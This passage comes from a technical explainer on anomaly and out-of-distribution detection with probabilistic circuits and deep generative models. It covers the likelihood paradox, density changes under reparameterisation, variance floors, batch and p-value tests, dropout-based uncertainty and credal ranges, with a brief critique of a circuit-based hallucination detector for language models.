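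*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the failure of simple likelihood tests doesn't prove that a model is badly fitted, and describes a different test, built on the same kinds of model, that worked well on the standard comparisons. The Gaussian example supports this argument, since the data with half the spread score higher even when Q equals P exactly. For images, though, fitting error is very likely part of the explanation. Adding even slight random noise to the photographs makes every image possible, so a perfect model would give house numbers a tiny density instead of zero. With noise of one grey level, an image that differs from the nearest photograph by 30 levels at every pixel value would score about 1.4 million nats below that photograph. Glow scored house numbers 2,300 nats above the photographs.

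An auditor also can't infer how good a model is from how well it detects strange inputs. Zhang and colleagues used a trained Glow model as the source of the data, so they knew the true densities, and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it. The second model fit those samples worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it separated them better from celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the true densities.

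### Where the question stood in 2026

The bias towards simple inputs also appears in newer models and in data other than images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it for rectified flows, a type of generative model. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found it in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers applied a distortion that smoothed the recordings, and the most heavily distorted ones got the highest likelihoods. Recordings with completely flat channels, which an auditor would want a monitor to catch, also got high likelihoods.

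*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) shows that the bias also appears among familiar inputs. Many independently trained networks ranked the unseen CIFAR-10 photographs similarly, with smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas at the top and fine detail at the bottom. According to the paper, earlier work explains parts of this, but it is still an open question why the pattern recurs across networks of such different designs.

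Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes a repair that needs no retraining. It compares each input with a stored set of training examples and distorts the input more the less it resembles them, which lowers the densities of unfamiliar inputs. This worked even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, which suggests that the method detects unfamiliar inputs mostly through the comparison with stored examples and that the density adds little.

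### Densities change with the coordinates

All of these explanations assume that density is the right measure of how familiar an input is. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the true density of P doesn't show which inputs are strange, because it depends on how someone chose to represent the data.

Suppose the time t between two alarms on a machine averages one hour and has density e⁻ᵗ, with t in hours. A gap of 0.1 hours has density 0.905 and a gap of 3 hours has density 0.050, so the short gap looks 18 times as normal. Many developers take the logarithm of a skewed column like this before fitting a model. The density of ln t is t × e⁻ᵗ, which is 0.090 for the short gap and 0.149 for the long one, so the long gap looks more normal. Both densities are exact and describe the same machine, but they rank the two gaps in opposite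 order.

The reason is that a density is probability per unit of length, and taking logarithms stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. In general,

new density = old density / (how much the new coordinate stretches the scale at that point)

One can choose the stretching to get any result. If the new coordinate is the percentile, meaning the share of gaps that are shorter, the 0.1-hour gap becomes 0.095 and the 3-hour gap becomes 0.950. Percentiles are evenly spread by definition, so the density is now 1 everywhere. Every gap looks equally normal, and a typical-set test can't help because all the scores are identical. With several variables, one can do the same by replacing each variable in turn with its percentile given the ones before it. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that in two or more dimensions, some change of coordinates always swaps the densities of two chosen points and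 leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

"Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection" argues that density alone can't define an anomaly. With unlimited data and a perfect model, the verdict on an input should be the same in any coordinates that carry the same information. A gap of 3 hours is equally strange whether someone records it in hours or in logarithms, but its density differs between the two.

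One can reject the principle that anomaly detection shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates. People who look for anomalies care about some differences more than others, and they can express this by choosing a scale. An engineer who works with the logarithm of the gap treats the step from 6 minutes to 12 as being as important as the step from 3 hours to 6. On this view, a detector that depends on its coordinates is using what the engineer knows. Zhang and colleagues offer a narrower reply, that an impossible input has zero density in every coordinate system, so relabelling can't make it look normal. That doesn't help with a circuit built from bell curves, which gives every record a nonzero density.

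The first objection seems right, and Le Lan and Dinh don't really oppose it, since they advise stating such knowledge openly and justifying the choice of representation. They criticise using whatever coordinates the data arrived in, without a reason. If the coordinates encode that knowledge, a successful detection is evidence for that choice of coordinates, and an exact density in badly chosen ones is of little use. An auditor can ask the developer why each column has the scale it has, and check whether the list of flagged records changes when a few columns are converted to logarithms and the circuit is refitted.

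Much of what a circuit computes doesn't depend on the scale. The probability that a gap exceeds 3 hours is 5% on every scale, though someone still has to choose which range to ask about. The probability of a failure given a gap of 3 hours also stays the same, because the same stretching factor appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For the same reason, the ratio of two models' densities is the same in all coordinates, which is another advantage of subtracting a second model's score. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this method requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like, which the second model provides.

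### Likelihood without a limit

Continuous data cause a further problem in training. Suppose a column records the flow through a pump in litres per second, in steps of 0.1, and 20% of the rows are exactly 0 because the pump is off. The circuit can give these rows their own bell curve, centred on 0 with weight 0.2 and standard deviation s. The density at 0 is then about

0.2 / (s × √(2π))

Dividing s by ten multiplies this density by ten, which adds ln 10 = 2.30 nats to the log density of each row with a zero. Averaged over all rows, the gain is 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.46 nats. Each further tenfold narrowing adds another 0.46 nats, so the likelihood has no maximum.

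Some narrowing is useful because it separates "off" from a small flow. At s = 0.01, the curve has almost no probability at 0.1, the smallest flow the meter can record. Narrowing it further to s = 0.000001 adds 1.84 nats per row but no knowledge, because the probability of every value the meter can show stays the same. The tree that missed the flag in the coin example lost 0.495 nats per record, so narrowing the curve on an unrelated column slightly more than tenfold could hide the loss from a similar fault in a circuit.

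Testing on unseen records doesn't reveal this, because 20% of them are also exactly 0, although it does reveal a narrow curve placed on a single unusual training value, since that value rarely appears again.

The narrow curve also produces the likelihood paradox in an ordinary table. If ten such pumps switch on and off independently, with flows spread evenly between 0 and 10 when on, and s is 0.000001, a zero scores about 13.8 nats more than any other flow. An ordinary row has two zeros. If the data link fails and all ten columns are 0, the row scores about 110 nats above an ordinary one, although all ten pumps should be off together only once in ten million rows.

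### Rounding, discretising and variance floors

Developers usually prevent unlimited likelihoods in one of three ways, and each affects the meaning of the score.

A developer can undo the rounding by adding random noise as wide as one recording step. The zeros are then spread over a width of 0.1, so an ever narrower curve on them no longer raises a model's score. Nalisnick and colleagues trained all the models in their 2018 experiments with such noise to bring the densities closer to probabilities, but house numbers still scored higher than photographs.

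The developer can also discretise by giving each recorded value the probability of its whole interval, such as 0.05 to 0.15 for a reading of 0.1. No probability can exceed 1, so the likelihood has a ceiling, and narrowing the curve at 0 beyond s = 0.01 adds less than a millionth of a nat per row. The row of ten zeros from the failed data link still scores about 26 nats above an ordinary row, instead of 110, because each zero has a probability of 0.2 and every other flow about 0.008. PixelCNN, which gave probabilities to discrete pixel values in the 2018 experiments, showed the paradox too. The interval width is also a choice. Halving it halves the probability of each non-zero flow but leaves the zeros at 0.2, so rows with many zeros look more familiar only because the meter is finer.

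The simplest fix is a variance floor, a smallest standard deviation that any bell curve in the circuit may have. But the curve at 0 will narrow until it reaches the floor, so the floor determines the score. Two otherwise identical circuits with floors of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by 0.46 nats per row for each column like this one, and that difference comes only from the setting. A floor that is too high, such as 0.5, would make the curve for "off" put 84% of its probability more than 0.1 away from zero, so the circuit would confuse pumps that are off with pumps that are barely running. The meter's precision gives a reasonable floor. Rounding to steps of 0.1 introduces an error with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a much narrower curve implies more precision than the meter has.

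## Detecting inputs the circuit was not trained on

People usually ask a circuit for a conditional probability rather than a density. The circuit computes it by dividing a joint density by the density of the evidence. The division removes the warning that a low evidence density would give, so an answer about an unusual input can look more certain than an answer about an ordinary one.

### How a conditional answer hides a strange input

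Suppose a workshop sorts parts into two classes by one gauge reading, x, and its circuit gives each class a weight of 0.5. Readings in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2, so the odds in favour of class 2 are e²ˣ.

| Reading x | Density | Probability of class 2 | Entropy of the class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
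| 1 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.998 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.999999998 | 0.00000004 |

The entropy in the last column ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 2 = 0.693, when both are equally likely.

A reading of 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer class, and its density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Yet the circuit gives class 2 a probability of 0.999999998, because class 2 accounts for nearly all of that density.

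The answer is correct if every reading comes from one of the two curves. But suppose one reading in a million comes from a broken gauge that returns any value between −50 and 50 with equal probability. Broken gauges contribute a density of 10⁻⁸ at x = 10, so the odds are about 20 billion to one that the gauge is broken. The circuit has no component for broken gauges, so no query can return these odds.

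The circuit has to compute the density of the evidence to answer a conditional query, so a developer can log it with every answer. A very low density is a good reason to distrust the answer, but an ordinary or high one isn't reassuring, because inputs unlike the training data can also have high densities.

### Circuits trained on house numbers

Ventola and colleagues tested this kind of overconfidence on images. They trained a circuit to classify the house-number digits in SVHN, then gave it object photographs from CIFAR-100 and CINIC and pictures from LSUN, which are mostly of scenes. Their rule flagged an image as unfamiliar if the entropy of its ten class probabilities was above a threshold. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the house numbers, the rule flagged only 24% of the LSUN pictures.

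They also varied the threshold across its range and measured the area under the curve of the share flagged. The areas below are percentages, and higher is better. In the rows, "dropout" means deleting random connections and measuring how much the output varies.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with tractable dropout inference | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
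| Circuit with 100 random dropout passes | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Plain neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Plain neural network with dropout | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet, a small image network | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |

The circuit did worse than the plain neural network but better than LeNet, so it isn't unusually bad. These areas are not AUROCs, and a rule that flagged every image, house numbers included, would score 100, so the error rates are easier to interpret. At its best threshold, the ordinary circuit wrongly rejected 28.7% of the house numbers and failed to flag 21.8% of the LSUN pictures.

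The entropy rule has the weakness shown in the gauge example, where it would accept x = 10 and flag x = 0, an ordinary reading. A density rule might have done better in this test, since the Glow model trained on house numbers didn't give photographs a higher density, but Ventola and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include one.

### Tractable dropout inference

Ventola and colleagues add the missing measure of how uncertain the circuit's parameters are. In neural networks, the usual way to estimate this uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout. A program deletes each connection with a small probability, evaluates the network, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. The spread of the results is the estimate. In a circuit, the program can calculate much of this spread without sampling.

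Let d be the probability of dropping a branch of a sum node and k = 1 − d the probability of keeping it. Each branch contributes its weight times its value N, or zero if it is dropped. On average, the sum node has the value

E(sum) = k × Σ wᵢ E(Nᵢ)

For the variance, take one branch. The average of its squared contribution, leaving out the weight, is k × (Var(N) + E(N)²), and the square of its average contribution is k² × E(N)². Subtracting the second from the first leaves k × (Var(N) + d × E(N)²). Adding up the branches, with a term for any that vary together, gives

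Var(sum) = k × Σ wᵢ² (Var(Nᵢ) + d × E(Nᵢ)²) + k² × Σ wᵢ wⱼ Cov(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

where the last sum runs over pairs of different branches. The children of a product node share no variables. If they also vary independently, the rules are

E(product) = Π E(Nᵢ)

Var(product) = Π (Var(Nᵢ) + E(Nᵢ)²) − Π E(Nᵢ)²

Input nodes have no branches to drop, so their variance is zero. One pass from the inputs to the top node then gives an expectation and a variance.

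In the rain circuit, the two branches contribute 0.432 and 0.024 to the probability of rain and a jam. With d = 0.1, the expectation is 0.9 × 0.456 = 0.410. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.432² + 0.024²) = 0.0168, so the standard deviation is 0.13, or 32% of the expectation.

The method is exact only for some circuits and some outputs. If two product nodes share a child further down, their values vary together, and in an arbitrary graph there is no closed formula for the covariance. Trees avoid this problem because they have no shared children, and the random structures that Ventola and colleagues use in their experiments have a simpler formula. For other graphs, they suggest either calculating upper and lower bounds on the covariance or ignoring it, which amounts to treating the shared child as two separate copies. Class probabilities are ratios of two varying quantities, so the method also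 has to approximate each ratio with the first few terms of a Taylor series.

The area for LSUN rose from 30 to 82, and the areas for the other two collections rose to about 65, a little below what 100 random passes achieved. At an intermediate threshold, the circuit rejected 13.2% of the house numbers and missed 10.2% of the LSUN pictures, both less than half the earlier error rates. When the researchers rotated MNIST digits by up to 90 degrees, the entropy rose earlier and further than it did without dropout, with no loss of accuracy. The entropy also rose with the severity of corruptions such as noise and simulated frost.

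It is less clear that the method measures uncertainty about the parameters. This uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow, but the formulas contain only the fitted weights, the node values and d. If a circuit were refitted on a hundred times as many records and its weights came out the same, the method would give the same variance. The developer also chooses d (0.2 for MNIST and 0.1 for SVHN), and for a single sum node, raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the standard deviation 50% larger relative to the expectation.

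Dropout also can't help in the gauge example. Suppose class 2 has ten identical branches instead of one, and a random pass deletes nine of them. The odds for class 2 at x = 10 fall from 485 million to one to 48 million to one, so the circuit is still nearly certain. Better knowledge of the parameters wouldn't help either, since they are already exactly right for ordinary parts. The success on images is therefore an experimental finding about those circuits, and an auditor should repeat the experiment before relying on the method for other data.

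In one such test, Bhumika K and colleagues got discouraging results from the dropout score on batches of 100 records from five ordinary tables. It detected 54.4% of the unfamiliar batches, barely more than the 54.2% detected by the plain likelihood at the top node. However, the score's main purpose is to qualify class predictions.

### Comparing a batch with every part of the circuit

Bhumika K and colleagues argue that a score taken only from the top node discards most of what a circuit computes. Their alternative, the hierarchical likelihood distance, uses the values of many nodes. It tests whether a batch of T records could have come from Q, in four steps:

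1. Choose a set of nodes before seeing the batch. The experiments used the input nodes and sum nodes.
2. Evaluate the circuit on each record and write down the value of every chosen node. Each value is the probability that the node gives to its own part of the record. Average these lists of values over the batch.
3. Compute the list that Q itself would produce on average, along with the variances and covariances of its entries.
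4. Raise an alarm if the distance between the two averages (the square root of the sum of squared gaps) is above a threshold.

Step 3 needs no sampling. A node's average value under Q is a sum over all combinations of the node's variables, where each term is the circuit's probability for the combination times the node's probability for it. If all product nodes split the variables according to the same tree, a program can multiply the two circuits and sum the result efficiently. The covariances need a product of three circuits.

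Take just two nodes of the rain circuit, the inputs for rain and for jams in its first product. The rain input is 0.9 on a rainy day and 0.1 on a dry one. Since Q gives rain a probability of 0.62, its average is

0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.596

The jam input averages 0.56. The variances are 0.151 and 0.086, and the covariance is 0.040.

Even if the batch does come from Q, its average differs from the exact one by chance. Let V be the sum of the variances, here 0.237, and C the sum of the squares of all entries in the covariance matrix, here 0.0335. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is

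√((V + 1.645 × √(2C)) / T)

With 100 days, this is 0.081. If 80 of the 100 days are rainy and 60 have jams, the average of the rain input is 0.74, the distance is 0.144, and the test raises an alarm.

The formula approximates the distribution of the squared distance with a bell curve, which works less well when a few nodes dominate the variance. It also assumes that averages over many records behave regularly, so it isn't reliable for a single record. The method currently covers only discrete data because densities have no upper limit, so the experimenters first sorted continuous columns into bins.

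Two different distributions can have the same node averages, as Bhumika K and colleagues acknowledge. The tree from the coin example is an extreme case, because every input node gives 0.5 to both values. Every record therefore produces the same list, and every batch has a distance of zero. The test would accept real records with the flag, but also a thousand records in which both coins are heads and the flag is up.

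### False alarms on the circuit's samples and on real data

The researchers trained each circuit on one class from a table, such as readings from a healthy motor, and treated another class, such as a particular fault, as unfamiliar. They did the same with pairs of MNIST digits. They measured how often the test raised an alarm at a target of 5% on three kinds of batch: samples drawn from the circuit, real familiar records left out of training, and real unfamiliar records.

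| Data and batch size | Circuit's own samples | Real familiar records | Unfamiliar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, 1 record | 5.9% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Tables, 10 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 71.6% |
| Tables, 100 | 6.6% | 8.6% | 98.7% |
| Tables, 1,000 | 6.1% | 17.8% | 100% |
| Full-size MNIST, 1 image | 14.9% | 12.1% | 64.1% |
| Full-size MNIST, 10 | 7.7% | 6.6% | 99.6% |
| Full-size MNIST, 100 | 6.9% | 16.7% | 100% |
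| Full-size MNIST, 1,000 | 6.1% | 82.3% | 100% |

With 1,000 records, the test kept close to its 5% target on samples from the circuit. But it raised an alarm on 18% of ordinary batches from the tables and 82% of ordinary batches of MNIST images. The exact averages and covariances describe Q, so the 5% target applies to data from Q, while real familiar data come from P.

Larger batches make this worse because the chance variation in a batch average shrinks as the batch grows, while the gap between P and Q stays the same. Suppose it really rains on 66% of days instead of the 62% in the rain circuit. The average of the rain input then moves by 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. The threshold for 100 days is 0.081, so an ordinary batch will usually pass. With 1,000 days the threshold falls to 0.026, and most ordinary batches will fail.

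For full-size MNIST, the paper attributes the false alarms to the circuit's poor fit and shows that samples from the circuit have broken, noisy strokes. Shrinking the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 7 × 7 reduced false alarms at 1,000 images from 82% to 18%. With batches of 2,500 table records, lowering the target false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% reduced false alarms on real data only from 62% to 39%.

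On the tables, the test flagged single unfamiliar records about as often as familiar ones (4.0% versus 3.7%). The 72% for batches of ten is an average of rates that range from 12% for Connect-4 (positions from a board game) to 98% for Sensorless (motor faults), which supplied ten of the 21 pairs of classes. Another comparison in the same paper, with the same kinds of node and the same batch size, gives an average of 37%, and only 12% for Sensorless. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so an auditor should be cautious about the 72%.

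The rival tests had more false alarms at 1,000 table records: 43% for the dropout score, 45% for the top-node likelihood, 75% for the typicality test, and 81% for a standard method that compares two samples directly. This is good evidence that the new test tolerates a slightly wrong circuit better than the others. But the rivals had to use samples from the circuit in place of real familiar records, which the experiment assumed were unavailable. An auditor who has such records can give them to the two-sample method, and its false alarm rate then no longer depends on the circuit.

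The squared distance is also a sum with one term per node, so the auditor can see which nodes contribute most and which variables they cover. When the familiar digit was 0 and the batch contained 8s, the largest contributions came from the middle of the image, where an 8 has a stroke that a 0 lacks. This evidence comes from a few illustrative pictures, and node scopes can overlap, so the ranking suggests where to look but does not identify a cause.

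### Exact p-values and the distribution they describe

*Membership Circuits* (Wittelsbach, Skryagin et al., ICML 2026 workshop) proposes a test of whether a single record belongs to a given distribution. The test computes a p-value at each node of the circuit and combines these from the bottom up. Each p-value is the probability, if the record does belong to the distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Wittelsbach and colleagues say that their p-values are exact and efficient to compute, and that they come with formal guarantees.

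An exact calculation needs a distribution that the computer can evaluate, and Q is the only one available. For the gauge, if "extreme" means low density, the p-value of x = 10 is the probability that Q produces a reading of 10 or more, or −10 or less, which is about 1 in 10¹⁹. This correctly shows that the reading doesn't belong to Q, which the class probability did not show.

The probability that the p-value is below 0.05 can differ between P and Q by at most the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). If that distance is 0.01, a test that flags 5% of Q's samples flags at most 6% of real familiar records. For a batch of T records, the limit is T times as large, up to 1, so with a distance of 0.01 and 100 records there is no guarantee. A single-record test is therefore much less sensitive to a slightly wrong circuit than a batch test. For whole images, though, TV(P, Q) may be close to 1, which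 would make the limit useless even for one record.

Wittelsbach and colleagues also report that the method shows when a circuit has failed to capture its original data set, which would address much of this problem. An auditor can check for this failure with any p-value by computing it for records from the original data set that were left out of training. If Q equals P and the data are continuous, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 18% of them are below 0.05, the 5% guarantee doesn't hold for the data the circuit is supposed to describe.

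An even spread wouldn't prove that the test detects every strange input, because the test reduces each record to one number. Zhang and colleagues proved that for every such test, there is some other source against which it does no better than chance, and their proof applies here too.

### A circuit that flags false statements by a language model

Circuits have also done well in detection tests. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) uses a circuit to catch hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. The method starts from the model's hidden state, a list of up to several thousand numbers that the network computes just before it chooses the next token. A small neural network compresses this list to 128 numbers, and the circuit scores them. When the score is low, meaning that the state is unlike those behind true answers,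 the system changes how it chooses the next token.

The average AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three sets of questions, across four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it was between 0.66 and 0.81. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the results to "exact density estimation".

The training explains much of this success. The circuit and the compressing network learned from 500 labelled states, 250 from true answers and 250 from false ones. The training objective rewarded high scores for true states and penalised any false state that scored less than 5 nats below a true one. Because the system had seen examples of what it was supposed to catch, it is closer to a classifier than to a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In the main experiments, the researchers also trained and tested it separately on each set of questions, and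 chose the alarm threshold from labelled answers.

None of the rival methods was an ordinary classifier trained on the same 500 labels, so the comparison can't show how much the circuit contributes. At most, it shows that density worked in coordinates a network had learned specifically to separate true from false. This agrees with Le Lan and Dinh's view that success at detecting anomalies depends on the choice of representation.

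The score isn't an exact density either. The circuit multiplies each input node's log-density by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which raises the density to that power. The area under a standard bell curve raised to the power 0.5 is about 2.24 instead of 1. The paper describes the output as unnormalized. An auditor can still rank states by the score, but shouldn't interpret it as a probability or compare it between separately trained circuits.

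The system also looks weaker during writing than the AUROCs suggest. The paper reports that the circuit triggered an intervention on 78% of prompts for the smallest language model. Half the answers in the test of these interventions were true to begin with, so if the 78% describes that test, the circuit flagged more than half of the true answers. The best variant preserved 79% of originally correct answers on average across the models. Some of the false alarms may arise because the circuit was trained on states from the ends of answers, while the system checks the state at every step of writing.

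An auditor who wants to use such a score should fix the threshold first, then test the score on questions not used in training. Nielsen and colleagues list as a limitation that the method needs labelled states in each new domain, and they leave open whether it works for larger models.

### Choosing the test and its reference data

The auditor has to decide whether to test single inputs or batches, and whether to set the threshold using real familiar records or the circuit's own samples.

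If the circuit's answers lead to immediate decisions, a warning is useful only if it applies to an individual input. To set the threshold, the auditor can keep 999 familiar real records out of training, score them and the new input for strangeness, and raise an alarm if at most 49 of the 999 look at least as strange as the new input. As in conformal prediction, if the familiar records and a familiar new input are exchangeable, the false alarm rate is at most 5% however wrong the circuit is. A bad circuit still makes the test worse at catching unfamiliar inputs.

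A 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day and ten are unfamiliar, a test that catches all ten also raises about 500 false alarms. Only one alarm in 51 is then real, and the staff will probably start ignoring them. A rate of 0.1% would give about ten false alarms a day, but guaranteeing that rate in this way takes at least 999 familiar records. With only 999, the test can raise an alarm only when the new input looks stranger than all of them.

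Batch tests are much better at detecting a change in the whole source, such as a replaced sensor, than at detecting a few strange records. In the experiments above, every unfamiliar batch came entirely from the other class. If only 10% of a batch is unfamiliar, the node averages move a tenth as far, and detecting the change takes about 100 times as many records. If the threshold was set from the circuit's own samples, a batch that large is also likely to raise a false alarm because of the circuit's faults.

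Setting a batch threshold directly on real data is expensive, because each familiar batch counts as only one case. A 5% guarantee for batches of 1,000 requires at least 19 familiar batches, or 19,000 records. A shuffling test is cheaper:

1. Take 1,000 familiar records and 1,000 new ones, and measure the distance between the two groups' average node values.
2. Mix the records, split them at random into two groups of 1,000, and measure the distance again. Do this 999 times.
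3. Raise an alarm if at most 49 of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one.

If both groups come from the same source, every split is equally probable, so the false alarm rate is again at most 5% for any circuit. But this condition is strict. If the familiar records are from summer and the new ones from winter, ordinary differences in weather may trigger an alarm. The auditor should check which variables moved, and how far, before concluding that the circuit is unreliable on the new records.

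Sometimes no real records are available, for instance because a hospital can share a fitted circuit but not its patients' data. The circuit's samples are then the only reference, and an alarm means that the new records don't fit Q, either because they are unfamiliar or because Q describes familiar patients badly. Judging by the 6.5% false alarm rate on real table records, batches of about ten limit the alarms caused by Q's poor fit, but they can reveal only large changes. The auditor can also ask the hospital to run the test on its own unused records and report how often it raises an alarm, so that the hospital shares one number and no patient data.

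## Replacing a single probability with a range

A circuit returns one number for each question, whether its weights were estimated from ten records or ten million. An auditor who wants to know how much an answer depends on those weights can vary them and report the lowest and highest results. This replaces the single distribution Q with a set of distributions, called a credal set.

### Letting the weights vary

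Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017), in *Credal Sum-Product Networks*, brought credal sets to circuits, and a journal article followed, *Robustifying sum-product networks* (Mauá, Conaty and colleagues, 2018). A credal circuit keeps the graph of a fitted circuit but lets the weights of each sum node take any value in a set. A common choice of set is ε-contamination, which contains all weights of the form

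(1 − ε) × fitted weights + ε × any weights that add up to 1

Take a sum node with weights 0.7 and 0.3 whose children have the values 0.9 and 0.2. Its nominal value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. With ε = 0.1, the fitted weights keep 90% of the total, which contributes 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.621. The lowest value puts the spare 10% on the worse child, and the highest puts it on the better one:

lowest = 0.621 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.641

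highest = 0.621 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.711

A program computes the range for a whole circuit by working up from the inputs, calculating a low and a high value for each node instead of a single value. It multiplies the low values together and the high values together at product nodes, and does the calculation above at sum nodes.

In the rain circuit, contaminating every distribution by 0.1, including those at the inputs, gives rain a probability between 0.520 and 0.683, and rain and a jam together a probability between 0.337 and 0.515. The exact range for the probability of a jam given rain is 0.618 to 0.775. Dividing the extremes of the first two ranges gives 0.494 to 0.990, which is too wide because the lowest numerator and the highest denominator need different weights. With the nominal probability of 0.7355, the delivery program avoids the boulevard because the threshold is 0.7. The exact range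 extends below 0.7, so that decision depends on weights that may be slightly wrong.

### Which questions stay efficient

One might object that varying thousands of weights at once gives up the tractability that made circuits attractive. For unconditional probabilities the objection is wrong. Mauá and colleagues prove that the lowest and highest values take polynomial time to compute, and the only extra work is a small optimisation at each sum node. Other questions are harder:

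| Question | In general | Efficient case |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest unconditional probability | Polynomial | All credal circuits |
| Lowest and highest conditional average | NP-hard | One queried variable, no shared nodes |
| Does one class win for all the weights? | coNP-complete | One class variable, no shared nodes |
| Does the most probable combination stay the same? | coNP-complete | Deterministic circuits with no shared nodes |

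The last row comes from *Efficient algorithms for robustness analysis of maximum a posteriori inference* (Villanueva Llerena and Mauá, 2020). A shared node is one that feeds into several others. Sharing would cause trouble in the rain circuit. To make a jam as improbable as possible given rain, the weights must make rain improbable in the first product, where jams are common, and probable in the second, where they are rare. If both products used the same input for rain, no choice of weights could do both. This conflict doesn't arise for unconditional probabilities, because lowering the value of any part of the circuit never raises the total.

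Mauá and colleagues point out that most structure-learning algorithms of the time produced circuits without shared nodes. That was a good reply in 2017, but many later circuits share nodes heavily, including the hidden Markov model in Ctrl-G. For one family of circuits with shared nodes, *Tractable inference in credal sentential decision diagrams* (Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues, 2020) gives a polynomial-time method whose conditional ranges may be too wide but never too narrow, and a polynomial-time check of whether a particular range is exact. So the method gives up some exactness for conditional queries on circuits with shared nodes, and an auditor should ask whether a reported range is exact or only an outer limit.

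### Whether fragile answers were the wrong ones

Mauá and colleagues tested credal circuits on 700 images of handwritten digits, 70 per digit. For each image they found the robustness, the largest ε at which the winning class stays the same for all the allowed weights. If an image has low robustness, even a narrow range of weights can change the answer. They didn't compare the widths of the ranges.

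| Measure, half the images used for training | Correct classifications | Wrong classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Median robustness | 0.0363 | 0.0029 |
| Highest robustness | 0.1524 | 0.0199 |
| Median gap between the best and second-best class | 0.0909 | 0.0880 |

Wrong answers were much more fragile than correct ones, although the gap between the two best classes was about the same for both. No wrong classification was robust to a contamination of 0.02, so flagging every answer that wasn't robust at that level would have caught all the mistakes, along with some correct answers. But the circuits were 99.31% accurate, which leaves two or three mistakes among the 350 test images in a split. The researchers repeated the random splits, but always on the same 700 images, so the figures for wrong answers may describe only a handful of unusual digits.

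Villanueva Llerena and Mauá also report that, when they filled in missing values and assigned several labels to one record, robustness often separated reliable from unreliable answers better than the circuit's own probabilities did. In *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018) pass the least robust classifications to a second circuit and report higher accuracy. They choose the robustness cut-off from the training data, so an auditor should test it on fresh records.

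### How wide the range should be

A fixed ε treats all weights as equally uncertain, but Villanueva Llerena and Mauá point out that fewer records reach the nodes deep in a circuit. For deterministic circuits they use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which bases the range on counts. If N records reached a sum node and n of them went to a particular child, that child's weight lies between n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s). A larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. With s = 1, a fixed ε of 0.1 gives every weight the range it would have after nine records, however many actually reached its node.

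This range shows how far the estimate moves as the prior (the assumption made before seeing data) changes, when the prior counts as much as s records. It does not measure sampling error. If seven of ten records went to the first child, the range for its weight with s = 1 is 0.636 to 0.727. That excludes 0.5, although a coin that landed heads seven times in ten could easily have a heads rate of 0.5.

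Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, build wider sets that contain every model whose training likelihood is at least a chosen fraction α of the best model's. To find the range for one class of a trained classifier, they shift that class's score up and down, without retraining, until the likelihood falls to this limit. For the ten records, the same rule with α = 0.15 allows weights from 0.40 to 0.91.

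### Distributions over the weights

A developer can give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) takes this approach, using beta distributions for the uncertain probabilities. (Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty from chance in the outcomes.) A beta distribution covers the values between 0 and 1 and gets narrower as records accumulate. The spread from tractable dropout inference, by contrast, depends on a dropout rate that the developer picks.

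Here is the node from before, with its children still worth 0.9 and 0.2, if seven of ten records went to the first child:

| Method | Range for the weight | Range for the node's value |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 to 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 1 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.71 |
| At least 15% of the best likelihood | 0.40 to 0.91 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| Beta distribution, middle 95%, uniform prior | 0.39 to 0.89 | 0.47 to 0.82 |

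The first two ranges are about a fifth as wide as the others, so an auditor has to know how the developer built a range before interpreting its width.

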